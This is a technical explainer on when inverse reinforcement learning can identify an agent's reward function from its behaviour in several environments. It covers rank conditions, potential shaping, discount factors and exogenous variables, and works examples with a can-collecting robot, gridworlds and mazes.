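In practice, different discount factors are more likely to come from different people than from one person at different times. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive care units that wean patients off ventilators at different speeds. If the units have the same goals, the faster ones may give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition. The theorem requires the observer to know the discount factors,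 but an observer would rarely know them in such a case.

In environment A, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can recover the wrong reward. Suppose the two agents have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but the observer believes that the second is 0.7. The assumed pair still passes the rank test, and the equations still have a solution that is unique up to a constant. That solution is 0, −0.9, 1.1 and 2, the shaped rewards that the second agent was supposed to rule out. The observer can't detect the mistake from the surplus equation either, because in A every assumed pair of distinct discount factors fits the two policies with some reward function.

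Yao and colleagues found the same problem in a small test environment with two agents. Every pair of discount factors they tried was compatible with exactly one reward function, up to a constant, and about 40% of these reward functions led to large errors in new tasks. They then used three agents in each of three test environments and searched all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01. Only the true combination was compatible with any reward function.

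A third agent can help because each additional agent adds more equations than unknowns, but it isn't always enough. Suppose a third agent in environment A has a discount factor of 0.2. The observer could assume factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55 instead of the true 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the shaped rewards would still fit all three policies. The reward function of Yao and colleagues' agents was easier to identify because it depended only on the state, whereas the observer of A allows the reward to depend on the action too.

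### Random problems and a gridworld

Rolland and colleagues first ran their rank test on random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions. The stacked matrix has 90 rows and 36 columns, so the test requires a rank of 35. The rank was 35 for all 100 random seeds. In a plotted example, the recovered reward matches the true one up to a constant.

This isn't surprising, because a lower rank would require many polynomials in the transition probabilities to all equal zero, which almost never happens by chance. The experiment is a good check on the method, but it is weak evidence about real environments. Their transition laws are not random, and a regularity shared by both environments can prevent the pair from settling the reward.

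In their second, more structured experiment, an agent moved up, down, left or right on a 10-by-10 grid. With probability 1 − α it moved as intended, or stayed put if the move would have taken it off the grid. Otherwise it ended up on a random neighbouring square. The noise level α was 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, and the discount factor γ was 0.9 in both. The reward depended on the square and on the direction, with penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up. The two environments passed the rank test, and the method recovered the reward up to a constant. It did so again when the noise level was fixed and only the discount factor varied.

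The equation for shared shaping terms shows why a change in noise is enough, even though the noise affects every action equally. Subtracting the equation for one action from that for another on the same square cancels the noise and leaves only the intended moves. The function 0.6w₁ − 0.8w₂ must therefore have the same value at the two squares those moves lead to. Moves from interior squares link squares two steps apart, and failed attempts to leave the grid link edge squares to their neighbours. Together they link the whole grid, so the function is constant and w₂ equals 0.75w₁ plus a constant.

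Putting that back into the original equation cancels the intended moves and leaves

0.25w₁(s) = 0.9 × 0.25 × (the average of w₁ over the neighbouring squares) + a constant

Dividing by 0.25 shows that w₁ minus 0.9 times its neighbourhood average is the same on every square. By the earlier argument about largest and smallest values, w₁ must be constant. The same calculation works for any two different noise levels below 1.

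### Other kinds of randomness

Rolland and colleagues show that these results still hold when another strongly convex penalty on the policy replaces the entropy bonus. The term λ log π(a|s) then becomes a different function of the action probabilities, so the same policies imply different rewards. But that term appears only on the right-hand side of the linear system, so the matrix on the left and the rank condition don't change.

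The argument needs a policy that shows how much better one action is than another. A strictly optimal agent's policy doesn't show this. An agent that usually takes the best action and otherwise picks one at random doesn't show it either, because the frequency of its mistakes doesn't depend on how much reward they lose. For both kinds of agent, the rank condition doesn't guarantee an answer.

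## What if the agent always takes a best action?

An optimal agent's behaviour shows only which action is best, so each choice gives the observer an inequality on the reward, whereas an entropy-regularised agent would give an equation. Observing the agent in more environments adds inequalities, which narrow the range of possible rewards but rarely leave only one.

### The Ng–Russell inequalities

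In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell work out which rewards make a policy π optimal when the reward depends only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and P_a the transition matrix of action a. Let P_π be the matrix whose row for each state comes from the action that π picks there. In the form that Amin and Singh use, π is optimal if and only if

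(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

where the inequality must hold in every state.

This condition is easiest to read from the right. The matrix (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows π. Multiplying by R gives the value of each state under π. Multiplying these values by P_π gives the average value of the next state if the agent follows π, and multiplying them by P_a gives the average if it takes action a. The condition is that no single departure from π leads to a better next state on average. The immediate reward drops out because it is the same for every action in a state. Checking single departures is enough because a policy is optimal if no single departure improves it.

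In environment A, a strictly optimal agent moves from state 0 to state 1 and stays there. With γ = 0.9, state 0 is worth R(0) + 9R(1) and state 1 is worth 10R(1). Moving from state 0 is at least as good as staying if 10R(1) ≥ R(0) + 9R(1), which simplifies to R(1) ≥ R(0). The condition for staying in state 1 simplifies to the same inequality. The observer learns which state has the higher reward, but not by how much. With two states this hardly matters, since shifting and rescaling turns any such pair of unequal rewards into (0, 1). With three or more states, the relative sizes of the differences affect behaviour, and the inequalities do not determine them.

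There is a similar description for rewards that also depend on the action. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write the consistent rewards in a form equivalent to

r(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − g(s, a)

where g is zero for the action the agent takes and can be any number from zero upwards for the others. It is the gap in long-run value between the best action and action a. For an entropy-regularised agent, the observer knows the corresponding term, λ log π(a|s), and only v is free. A strictly optimal agent leaves v free and the size of every gap as well. For the can-collecting robot, the consistent rewards then fill a five-dimensional region instead of a two-dimensional one.

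In practice, the two agents can be hard to tell apart. At a temperature of 0.01, the entropy-regularised robot would wait about once in 30 billion visits to the low-charge state, so any record of realistic length would look like a strictly optimal agent's.

### What further environments cut away

Amin and Singh assume that every reward lies between a known minimum and maximum. Together with these bounds, the inequalities describe a polytope, a region with flat faces. Behaviour in a second environment gives a second polytope, and the true reward must lie in both. Each further environment either shrinks the region where the polytopes overlap or leaves it unchanged.

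The observer can never rule out that the agent is indifferent, because if all the rewards are zero, the left-hand side of every inequality is zero, whatever the environment and the policy. The inequalities also can't determine the scale of R, because multiplying R by a positive number never reverses an inequality. Without the bounds, the region would be a cone with the all-zero reward at its tip.

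In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. This excludes the all-zero reward but still allows a reward that is the same for every state and action. They warn that a solver may return this constant reward, since it satisfies all the constraints.

The paper itself studies a single environment with several imperfect demonstrators, each of whom falls short of the best possible average reward by at most a known ε. Here too, each demonstrator contributes a region of reward functions, and the observer keeps the part common to all of them. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink that part if it spends a share α of its discounted time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and its ε is below α/n, where n is the number of pairs already visited.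 This is because one of the remaining candidates gives a reward of 1/n for each pair already visited and 0 for every other pair. Every earlier demonstrator earns the maximum under this reward function, but the new one falls short by α/n, which is more than its ε allows, so the observer can discard it. A strictly optimal agent has no such reason to visit new pairs in an unchanged environment, but a change in the environment can lead it to do so.

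### Moving the walls

In Amin and Singh's maze, the agent heads for square x, and square y may or may not be rewarding too. We can use this maze to see the cuts one at a time. We also write x and y for the rewards of the two squares, and assume all other squares have a reward of zero. The discount factor is 0.8, as in their simulations.

The original maze already limits how large y can be, because an agent that starts on y leaves it. Suppose x is five steps away. The agent could stay and collect y at every step, or walk to x and collect it from the fifth step on. It leaves, so y is at most 0.8⁴x, or about 0.41x. Its behaviour is also consistent with y = 0.

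One way to test whether y is rewarding is to move the walls so that the agent is shut in with y and cut off from x, then see whether it goes to y. However, an agent with y = 0 might also go there, because it is indifferent. This is the same problem as with the all-zero reward, but limited to one part of the maze.

In Amin and Singh's last maze, the agent prefers a reward of y that is 4 steps away to a reward of x that is 11 steps away. It can start collecting y seven steps sooner, so with a discount factor of 0.8, y must be at least 0.8⁷x, or about 0.21x. This rules out y = 0 for any positive x.

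The polytope is easy to draw here because only two rewards are unknown. Suppose both lie between 0 and 10, so the possible pairs (x, y) fill a square. The original maze cuts the square to a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 4.1). The last maze cuts away the lower part, leaving a thinner triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 2.1) and (10, 4.1). The observer now knows that y is between 21% and 41% of x, but every triangle still has a corner at (0, 0), and the observer can't tell how far from that corner the true pair lies.

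More mazes can narrow the range. Suppose the reward at y is a tenth of the reward at x. An agent standing on y then leaves if x is 11 steps away and stays if x is 12 steps away. An observer who saw both would place y's reward between 8.6% and 10.7% of x's. Because distances come in whole steps, this comparison can't narrow the range any further. Other choices, such as whether the agent makes a detour through y on its way to x, have different thresholds and might do so.

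A finite number of environments will usually still leave a range of possible rewards. If the agent strictly prefers its chosen action to every alternative in every state, then all the inequalities are strict. Since there are finitely many of them, they all still hold after any small enough change in the rewards, so the consistent set contains a neighbourhood of the true reward. The exception is when the agent is indifferent between two routes. It may then take one route in one maze and the other in the next, and the two inequalities can combine into an equation.

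Two environments can be enough to identify the reward function of an entropy-regularised agent. If the agent always takes a best action, the observer can only estimate the reward function to a chosen precision, and greater precision generally takes more environments. An observer who can design the environments can reach that precision quickly with a binary search.

### Known task rewards in an unchanged environment

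An observer may also see the agent perform several tasks in the same environment, each with a different known reward added to the agent's own. The observer can learn more about the agent's reward from these additional tasks if the agent is strictly optimal, but not if it is entropy-regularised.

Suppose first that the agent is entropy-regularised with true reward r, and that r′ differs from r by a shaping term. In a task with extra reward T, the totals r + T and r′ + T differ by the same shaping term. The transition law and discount factor are unchanged, so the shaping space is too, and both totals lead to the same policy. Any reward function that explains the agent's behaviour in one task therefore explains it in all of them. If the observer doesn't know the temperature, a second task can reveal it, because the agent's response to a known change in reward shows how sharply it reacts to rewards.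 But the observer still knows the reward only up to the original shaping space.

An observer can use extra rewards to measure the gaps in value between a strictly optimal agent's actions. On a low charge, the robot's best action is to recharge, and waiting is worth 0.24 less. Suppose it receives a bonus for every step it spends waiting on a low charge. It ignores a bonus of 0.2 but starts waiting at a bonus of 0.3, so the observer learns that the gap is between 0.2 and 0.3. Testing bonuses between those values would narrow the range.

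The bonus also identifies the scale of the robot's own rewards, because if they were twice as large, it would take twice the bonus to change its behaviour. Amin and colleagues prove that once known task rewards are available, adding a constant is the only change to a state-only reward that never affects behaviour.

If the environment stays the same, adding rewards can reveal only the gaps, because shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal and the agent still makes the same choices under r and r′ in every task. After many well-chosen tasks, an observer knows about as much about a strictly optimal agent's reward as they would learn from one fully known policy of an entropy-regularised agent with a known temperature.

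Amin and colleagues obtain a stronger result by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, which rules out most shaping terms. In their setting, a learner proposes a policy for each task, and a person demonstrates the optimal behaviour whenever the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. The environment is fixed, but the learner can choose the task rewards.

How much the learner can find out depends on how much the agent controls. Amin and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy, the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state. If the agent's actions have no effect, all policies have the same occupancy and are equally good in every task, so the learner gains nothing from any demonstration. More generally, every policy may collect the same total from some pattern of rewards across the states. The learner then can't tell how much of that pattern the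 person's reward contains.

To measure how far an environment is from this situation, they subtract the average occupancy from each policy's occupancy and find the direction in which the policies differ least. The amount of variation in that direction, a singular value of the resulting matrix, is called the spread. If the spread is positive, some sequence of task rewards, with a length on the order of d² log(d/ε), leads to an estimate in which every state's reward is off by at most

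ε√((K − 1)/2) / spread

Here K is the number of policies, and d is the number of states minus one, because one state's reward is set to zero as a reference point. K can be enormous, but the bound also holds for a smaller selection of policies, so the learner can use a few policies that differ a lot from each other.

Environment A shows how the spread affects the bound. Suppose the agent starts in state 0 and we consider only two policies, one that heads for state 1 and stays there and one that never leaves state 0. The bound is then ε divided by the difference in the time they spend in state 1. If "move" always works, this difference is 1 and the error is at most ε. If "move" works one time in a hundred, the difference is about 0.09 and the bound is about 11 times as large.

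### Choosing from what is left

An observer who can't collect more data must still decide what to do with the remaining region. Amin and Singh extend Ng and Russell's selection rule to several environments by using each state's smallest gap across them. They acknowledge that any such rule is a heuristic.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from what the observer wants to do with the reward, such as planning in a new environment or predicting which of two policies a person would prefer. For each decision, they find the worst outcome under any reward function consistent with the observed behaviour, and they choose the decision whose worst case is least bad. The true reward is one of the consistent ones, so the actual loss can't exceed this worst case, which the observer can calculate in advance. If the worst case is unacceptable,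 the only remedies are more data or a weaker guarantee.

In their example, a simulated person called Alice drives on a three-lane road and values three kinds of object at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to predict how much more reward she would get from always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of evidence, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, leave a set of possible reward functions that give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, whereas the prediction from an arbitrary reward function in the set could be off by as much as 1.64. The guarantee is still weak, since the evidence doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers.

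Rob-ReL, an algorithm for predictions of this kind, works from samples and accepts demonstrations from several environments. With enough data, its error exceeds the ideal worst case by no more than a chosen margin. However, the proof requires that some reward function satisfy every constraint with some slack. No reward function can do that for a demonstration that must be exactly optimal, because no policy does better than the optimum. The observer therefore has to allow each demonstrator to fall slightly short of optimal, and the theorem requires more data as this allowance shrinks.

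In their paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli object that worst-case choices can be too cautious and hard to compute, and that they depend on the bounds placed on the rewards. They propose minimising the average loss over the consistent reward functions instead. This is simple because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function, or centroid. The observer can therefore plan with the centroid.

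The average still depends on which rewards are included, since the consistent set is unbounded. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others before the observer has seen anything. They place bounds on the value function and the gaps instead, so that the consistent set has the same volume for every policy the agent might show. For a strictly optimal agent, the centroid then gives 1 to the action the agent took in each visited state and 0 to the other actions in that state. In unvisited states, all actions get the same reward. For an entropy-regularised agent that visits every state, the centroid is the logarithm of the policy.

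Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward in the original environment, but this guarantee doesn't extend to other environments. If the agent has visited every state, copying its old policy earns a centroid reward of 1 at every step under any transition law, and no policy can earn more. So the can-collecting robot would keep trying its broken dock. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow actions in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, so that "left" moved the agent right, the resulting policies largely repeated the demonstrated actions.

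If the observer has also seen the agent in a second environment, the averaging argument also applies to the smaller set of rewards that explain both policies. But the simple formulas work only for a single environment, so the observer would have to compute the new average numerically.

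## When do further environments add nothing?

For an entropy-regularised agent, a new environment helps only if it rules out a reward term that the shaping spaces of all the earlier environments share. Two environments can differ in every transition probability and still have the same shaping space, in which case the second adds nothing. In other cases, the shaping spaces of all the environments the observer could find have some term in common, so no further environment can rule it out.

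### A pair that differs and still fails

Environments C and D both have two states, 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.5. The actions are "stay" and "move", and neither is reliable:

| | Environment C | Environment D |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay" keeps the agent where it is | 50% | 70% |
| "Move" takes it to the other state | 75% | 50% |

Take the potential (−1, 1) in C and (−1.25, 1.25) in D. The shaping term v(s) − 0.5E[v(s′)] comes to:

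| | Environment C | Environment D |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 0 | −1 − 0.5 × 0 = −1 | −1.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −1 |
| Move from state 0 | −1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −1.25 | −1.25 − 0.5 × 0 = −1.25 |
| Stay in state 1 | 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1 | 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Move from state 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 | 1.25 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.25 |

The two columns are the same. Each shaping space is a plane that contains the constants and this term, so the planes coincide. The matrix in the rank condition has rank 2, but identifying the reward up to a constant requires rank 3. An observer who has seen the agent in C learns nothing more about its reward by watching it in D.

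The added reward penalizes moving from state 0 by 0.25 relative to staying, but it also raises the value of state 1 relative to state 0. In C, that increase is 2, and choosing "move" raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 25 percentage points. After discounting, the gain from moving is 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25, which cancels the penalty. In D, "move" raises the chance by only 20 points, but the agent tends to remain longer in whichever state it reaches, so the relative value of state 1 rises by 2.5 and the gain is again 0.25.

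C and D belong to a larger family of such environments. With this discount factor, any environment where "stay" works with probability p and "move" with probability 1.375 − 1.25p has the same shaping space as C. For example, "stay" could always work and "move" could work one time in eight. An observer who watched the agent in a hundred of these environments would know no more about the reward than after the first. But such a coincidence is rare, and a single environment outside this family would determine the reward.

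For a strictly optimal agent, one environment can make another redundant without the reverse being true. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two small gridworlds that have the same reward but different layouts. Every reward function that explains optimal behaviour in the first layout also explains it in the second, but some that explain it in the second don't explain it in the first. An observer who has already seen the agent's behaviour in the first layout therefore learns nothing more about the reward from the second.

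They also generated pools of 50 environments with a common reward. A program that knew the reward picked environments and demonstrations to cover every constraint that the training environments could place on that reward. On average, it needed demonstrations from 4.3 environments in one domain and 5.5 in another. With the same budget, demonstrations picked at random came from slightly more environments (5.2 and 7.1) but covered only a small fraction of the constraints.

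### Variables the agent cannot influence

Suppose the lights in the can-collecting robot's office run on a timer. The state now records both the battery charge and whether the lights are on. The robot may find more cans when the lights are on, but nothing it does affects the timer. The lights are an exogenous variable, which means that their next setting depends only on their present one. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, even if the timer works differently in every environment.

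To see why, suppose the robot receives an extra reward of 1 at every step when the lights are on, with γ = 0.9. If the lights change at half of all steps, this adds 5.5 to the robot's expected total when it starts with the lights on and 4.5 when it starts with them off. If they change at one step in ten, the amounts are 6.8 and 3.2. These amounts depend on the timer in each office but not on what the robot does, so the robot has no reason to behave differently, and the observer can't tell whether the extra reward exists.

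The same argument works for any reward f that depends only on the exogenous variable. Let w be the total discounted f that the agent can expect from the present step onward. Then w(s) = f(s) + γE[w(s′)], or

f(s) = w(s) − γE[w(s′)]

which is a shaping term. The potential w changes from one environment to the next because the timer does, but f stays the same, so f lies in every shaping space. An exogenous variable with m values therefore gives the shaping spaces at least m dimensions in common, one for each value. Only one of these is the harmless constant. Exogenous variables also combine. With two settings of the lights and four kinds of weather, m is 8.

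A program that learns how to act from a reward signal can ignore the exogenous part of the reward. In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) prove that when a reward splits into an exogenous part and a remainder, a policy that is optimal for the remainder alone is optimal for the whole, because the exogenous part of the value does not depend on the policy.

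The unknown term also doesn't matter for predicting the robot's behaviour in another office where the lights run on a timer, because it is a shaping term there too. But suppose the new office has a light switch the robot can press. If the robot gets an extra 1 per step with the lights on, turning them on for good is worth 10 more than leaving them off. If it gets an extra −1, it should turn them off. Both reward functions fit everything the robot did in the offices with timers. The observer may have learned exactly how the robot ranks its actions with the lights on and with them off, without learning which setting it prefers.

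Economic applications have the same problem. A record of how a firm invests when it cannot influence demand doesn't determine how much it would spend on advertising to raise demand.

A variable is exogenous only if it is independent of the rest of the state as well as of the action. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which the probability of moving to state 3 is 30% from state 1, 20% from state 2 and 50% from state 3, whichever action the agent takes. The agent can still influence how often it visits state 3 later by steering towards state 1 or state 2. Observing the agent with two discount factors isn't enough to identify the reward, since the rank is 4 and identification needs 5, but adding a third is enough. If the variable were truly exogenous, no further observation would help.

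### States the agent never reaches

The rank condition requires the observer to know the agent's policy even in states the agent never visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for an entropy-regularised agent in one environment, the distribution of the agent's paths identifies the reward up to potential shaping and any change to the rewards of state-action pairs the agent never visits.

Suppose every office the observer has seen contains a storeroom that the robot can't enter. The robot's rewards inside the storeroom appear in none of the observer's equations, so they could be anything. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain that the observed behaviour isn't sensitive to the reward in an unreachable state, so the observer can't estimate that reward however many trajectories they collect.

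Adding more offices with locked storerooms won't help, but adding one with an open storeroom can. If the robot's behaviour in the other offices has already revealed the immediate reward for trying the door, its readiness to go through the open door shows how much being in the storeroom is worth. Its choices inside then reveal the rewards there.

A strictly optimal agent, however, may never enter the storeroom even when it is open. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in such states can vary greatly, but they can't be so high that going there would be optimal. The observer therefore gets an upper limit on what the storeroom is worth to the robot, but no lower limit.

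### Transitions that never change

Environments can also differ in ways that don't help identify the reward. Suppose they all have the same discount factor γ, and some potential w has the same expected value at the next state in every environment, for each current state and action. The shaping term w(s) − γE[w(s′)] is then the same in every environment, so the observer can't tell whether the reward includes it.

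Counting the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ between two environments can show that the two are not enough. Each such pair places one restriction on w, and the other pairs place none. With |S| states, ruling out every potential except the constants takes at least |S| − 1 restrictions, so the two environments must differ in at least that many state-action pairs. In the earlier example with four states, any two of the three environments differed in only two pairs, one fewer than required.

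The robot's broken dock changes a single pair, recharging on a low charge. In a one-room office with two states, that is just enough. A building with three rooms and one dock has six states, and the fault still changes only one pair. If waiting always leaves the robot's room and charge unchanged, the two shaping spaces now share five dimensions, four more than the constants account for. The fault still helps to show why the robot docks, but the observer can't tell whether the robot goes to the third room because it is rewarded for the trip or for being there.

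Jamming some of the doors between rooms would help with that. So would a change in the robot's discount factor.

A set of environments can have several of these problems at once. Rolland and colleagues tested an investment model in two environments that differed only in an exogenous productivity process. Capital followed the same rule in both, and the rank was 552 instead of the required 799.

### Checking a set of environments in advance

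An observer who knows the transition laws, the discount factors and where the agent starts can look for all these problems before collecting any demonstrations:

1. List the states the agent can reach in each environment. If it can't reach a state in any of them, the rewards there will stay unknown.
2. Look for parts of the state that evolve on their own. If together they can take m values, at least m dimensions of the reward will remain free.
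3. If the discount factor never changes, count the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ from those in the first environment, and add up the counts for all the other environments. A total below |S| − 1 rules out identification.
4. Compute the rank. For k environments in which the agent can reach every state, k|S| minus the rank is the number of dimensions that remain free, and the aim is 1.
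5. If more than one dimension remains, solve for the shared shaping terms and check whether they would affect behaviour in the environments of interest.
6. Add a candidate environment and repeat the calculation. If the number of free dimensions doesn't fall, the candidate can't reveal any new part of the reward.

If the agent can't reach every state, the observer has to remove rows and columns from the matrix in step 4. For two environments, the observer keeps only the rows for states the agent reaches in both. The observer also drops the column for a state's value in an environment if the agent doesn't reach that state there. The target rank is then the number of remaining columns minus one.

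A candidate that adds no new dimension in step 6 may still be worth observing, because more demonstrations reduce the sampling error in what the observer can already estimate. The number also cannot fall below a certain minimum. In a gridworld with four wind directions, Rolland and colleagues found no further improvement after four environments.

Any dimension that step 4 finds free is also free for a strictly optimal agent, but passing the rank test doesn't guarantee that such an agent's reward function can be identified.

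Step 4 can also give the wrong result when the transition probabilities are estimates, because a small error can make a redundant pair look informative. Suppose the observer of C and D estimates that "stay" works 71% of the time in D, when the true figure is 70%. The computed rank is then 3, so the pair seems to pass.

Rolland and colleagues guard against this with the matrix's singular values, which measure how close it is to losing rank. The smallest is always zero because of the constants. If the second smallest, σ, is also zero, the shaping spaces share something more. They prove that the true matrices pass the rank test if

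σ > ε√(2|A|) × max(γ₁, γ₂)

where |A| is the number of actions and ε is a bound on the error in each estimated transition matrix (in the spectral norm, the most that the error matrix can stretch a vector of length 1). In the example, σ is 0.006. An error of one percentage point in "stay" corresponds to an ε of 0.02, which makes the right-hand side 0.02 as well, so the test correctly withholds approval.

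For environments A and B, which do identify the reward, σ is 0.042. They pass the test once ε is below 0.023, which requires knowing how often "move" works to within about one percentage point. A pair that fails the test may still prove informative with better estimates. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many observed transitions.

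## How does the answer change with what the reward may depend on?

The rank condition applies to rewards that depend on the state and the action. The observer needs more environments if the reward may depend on more variables. For an entropy-regularised agent and n states, the observer needs more than n environments if the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state, typically two if it depends on the state and the action, and often only one if it depends on the state alone.

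### Rewards that depend on the next state

When the can-collecting robot searches on a low charge, it gets a reward of 2 if the battery lasts and −3 if it doesn't. We averaged these to −0.5 because each happened half the time. With a better battery that runs out on only one such search in ten, the average would be 1.5. The robot's goals are the same as before, but r(s, a) has changed. A reward of the form R(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state, stays the same.

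Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. This seems to contradict the finding that environments A and B, which have the same discount factor, together rule out every shaping term except the constants.

Both results are correct because they concern different functions. Ng, Harada and Russell's term, v(s) − γv(s′), depends on the state s′ that the agent reaches, and as a function of s and s′ it is the same in every environment. The rank condition concerns the average of this term over next states, v(s) − γE[v(s′)], which changes with the transition law.

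For example, with the potential (0, 1), shaping subtracts 0.9 from the reward for going from state 0 to state 1. In A, "move" always works, so it makes no difference whether the penalty is for arriving in state 1 or for choosing "move". In B, "move" works half the time. A penalty for arriving then averages 0.45, which equals the shaping term for B, so behaviour doesn't change. A penalty for choosing "move" is still 0.9, and the extra 0.45 changes behaviour. Behaviour in B therefore rules out the shaped reward only if the observer assumes that the reward doesn't depend on where the agent ends up.

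Without that assumption, shaping terms remain, but they are harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same. Skalse and Abate show that they can matter when it changes. In their example, an agent can go from a first state straight to a third, or detour through a second. If the reward for entering the second state rises by γ₁X and the reward for leaving it falls by X, the two changes cancel under a discount factor of γ₁, but under γ₂ they change the value of the detour by (γ₁ − γ₂)X. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and X is 100, the detour gains 10, which may be enough to reverse the agent's choice.

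Next-state rewards also introduce a more serious ambiguity. The agent responds only to the average of R(s, a, s′) over the next states, so raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another can leave its behaviour unchanged. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. They prove that an entropy-regularised agent's policy determines a next-state reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping.

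They also prove that behaviour in the old environment can leave such a reward completely unconstrained wherever the transition law changes. For any choice of numbers, one for each state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ, some reward function fits the agent's old behaviour perfectly and has those numbers as its average rewards in the new environment. For each pair, the old environment fixes one weighted average of the rewards R(s, a, s′), and the chosen number fixes another. The weights are two different probability distributions, which are linearly independent, so the two equations always have a solution.

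In A, for instance, the agent never both chooses "move" in state 0 and fails to leave. The reward for that outcome could be 100 without affecting the agent's behaviour in A. In B, the agent would receive the 100 on half its attempts to move.

Skalse and Abate give an example on a grid that wraps around at the edges. On slippery ground, an agent that steps right lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any step that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down", so the agent behaves the same under either. On firm ground, where every step goes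 where the agent intends, the agent goes right under the first reward function and left under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that, however slightly the transition law has changed, reward functions compatible with the old behaviour can be 1 apart in the new environment, the maximum on their distance scale of 0 to 1.

With n states and k actions, there are n²k unknown rewards. Because of shaping, n dimensions of these stay undetermined however many environments with the same discount factor are observed. Each environment provides n(k − 1) independent action probabilities, so an observer needs at least (nk − 1)/(k − 1) environments to determine the rest, which is always more than n. With two states and two actions the minimum is three, and three are almost always enough. With 100 states and four actions the minimum is 133.

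A modeller can avoid next-state rewards by adding states. If "awaiting rescue" were a separate state, the robot could receive its −3 there, and the reward would again depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues point out that adding states is usually a formality when describing a task, but not when inferring a reward, because the observer may have no data on the added states.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

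If the reward depends only on the state, all actions in a state earn the same immediate reward. Any difference in how often the agent picks them must come from where they lead. Subtracting the reward formula for action b from the one for action a gives

λ log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = γE_a[v(s′)] − γE_b[v(s′)]

where E_a and E_b are averages over the next state after each action. The observer can solve these equations for v and then calculate the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if the equations have a solution. That reward is unique up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only ones with the same average next value after every action.

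Environment A meets this condition because "stay" and "move" lead to different states. In state 0 the log odds of moving are 0.9, so 0.9 = 0.9 × [v(1) − v(0)]. State 1 is therefore worth 1 more than state 0, and the equation for state 1 gives the same answer. The reward formula then gives, from A alone, the same rewards that previously required both A and B.

Rolland and colleagues note that an observer can identify a state-only reward from one policy in exactly the environments where they can identify any state-action reward by comparing policies under two discount factors.

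If no state-only reward fits exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest solving the equations by least squares, which gives a reward that, in a certain sense, depends on the action as little as possible.

Justin Fu and colleagues, who introduced adversarial IRL in 2018, had given a simpler condition. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, perhaps by different actions. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. Fu and colleagues call an environment "decomposable" if all its states are linked, and Cao and colleagues call it "reward-decomposable".

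A knight on a chessboard shows how this can fail. Every move changes the colour of its square, so no black square is linked to a white one. The colour is an exogenous variable because the knight's choice of move doesn't affect it. An observer could learn how the knight ranks the white squares and how it ranks the black ones, but not whether it gets an extra reward for standing on white. If the knight were allowed to pass, all 64 squares would be linked.

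Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what the condition requires of the agent's actions, and that on some readings it isn't sufficient. For example, if the agent has only one action, every state may be linked to every other, but its behaviour reveals nothing. They proved that the condition is necessary and sufficient if all transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcomes as it has possible next states. In both cases, if the average of v over the next states is the same after every action, v must be equal at all the states one step away. The links between states extend this equality to the whole environment, so v must be constant.

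### Known features

An observer may know what the agent cares about, but not how much. Rolland and colleagues model this as a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. A state-only reward is a special case, with one feature for each state.

The weights remain ambiguous only if some combination of the features lies in the shaping space of every observed environment. For two environments, Rolland and colleagues test this by adding d columns for the features to the rank matrix, and rows that require a shaping term to be a combination of the features. To identify the reward up to a constant, the matrix must have rank 2|S| + d − 1 if some combination of the features is constant, and 2|S| + d otherwise. In the second case, the observer recovers the reward exactly, because no choice of weights can add a constant.

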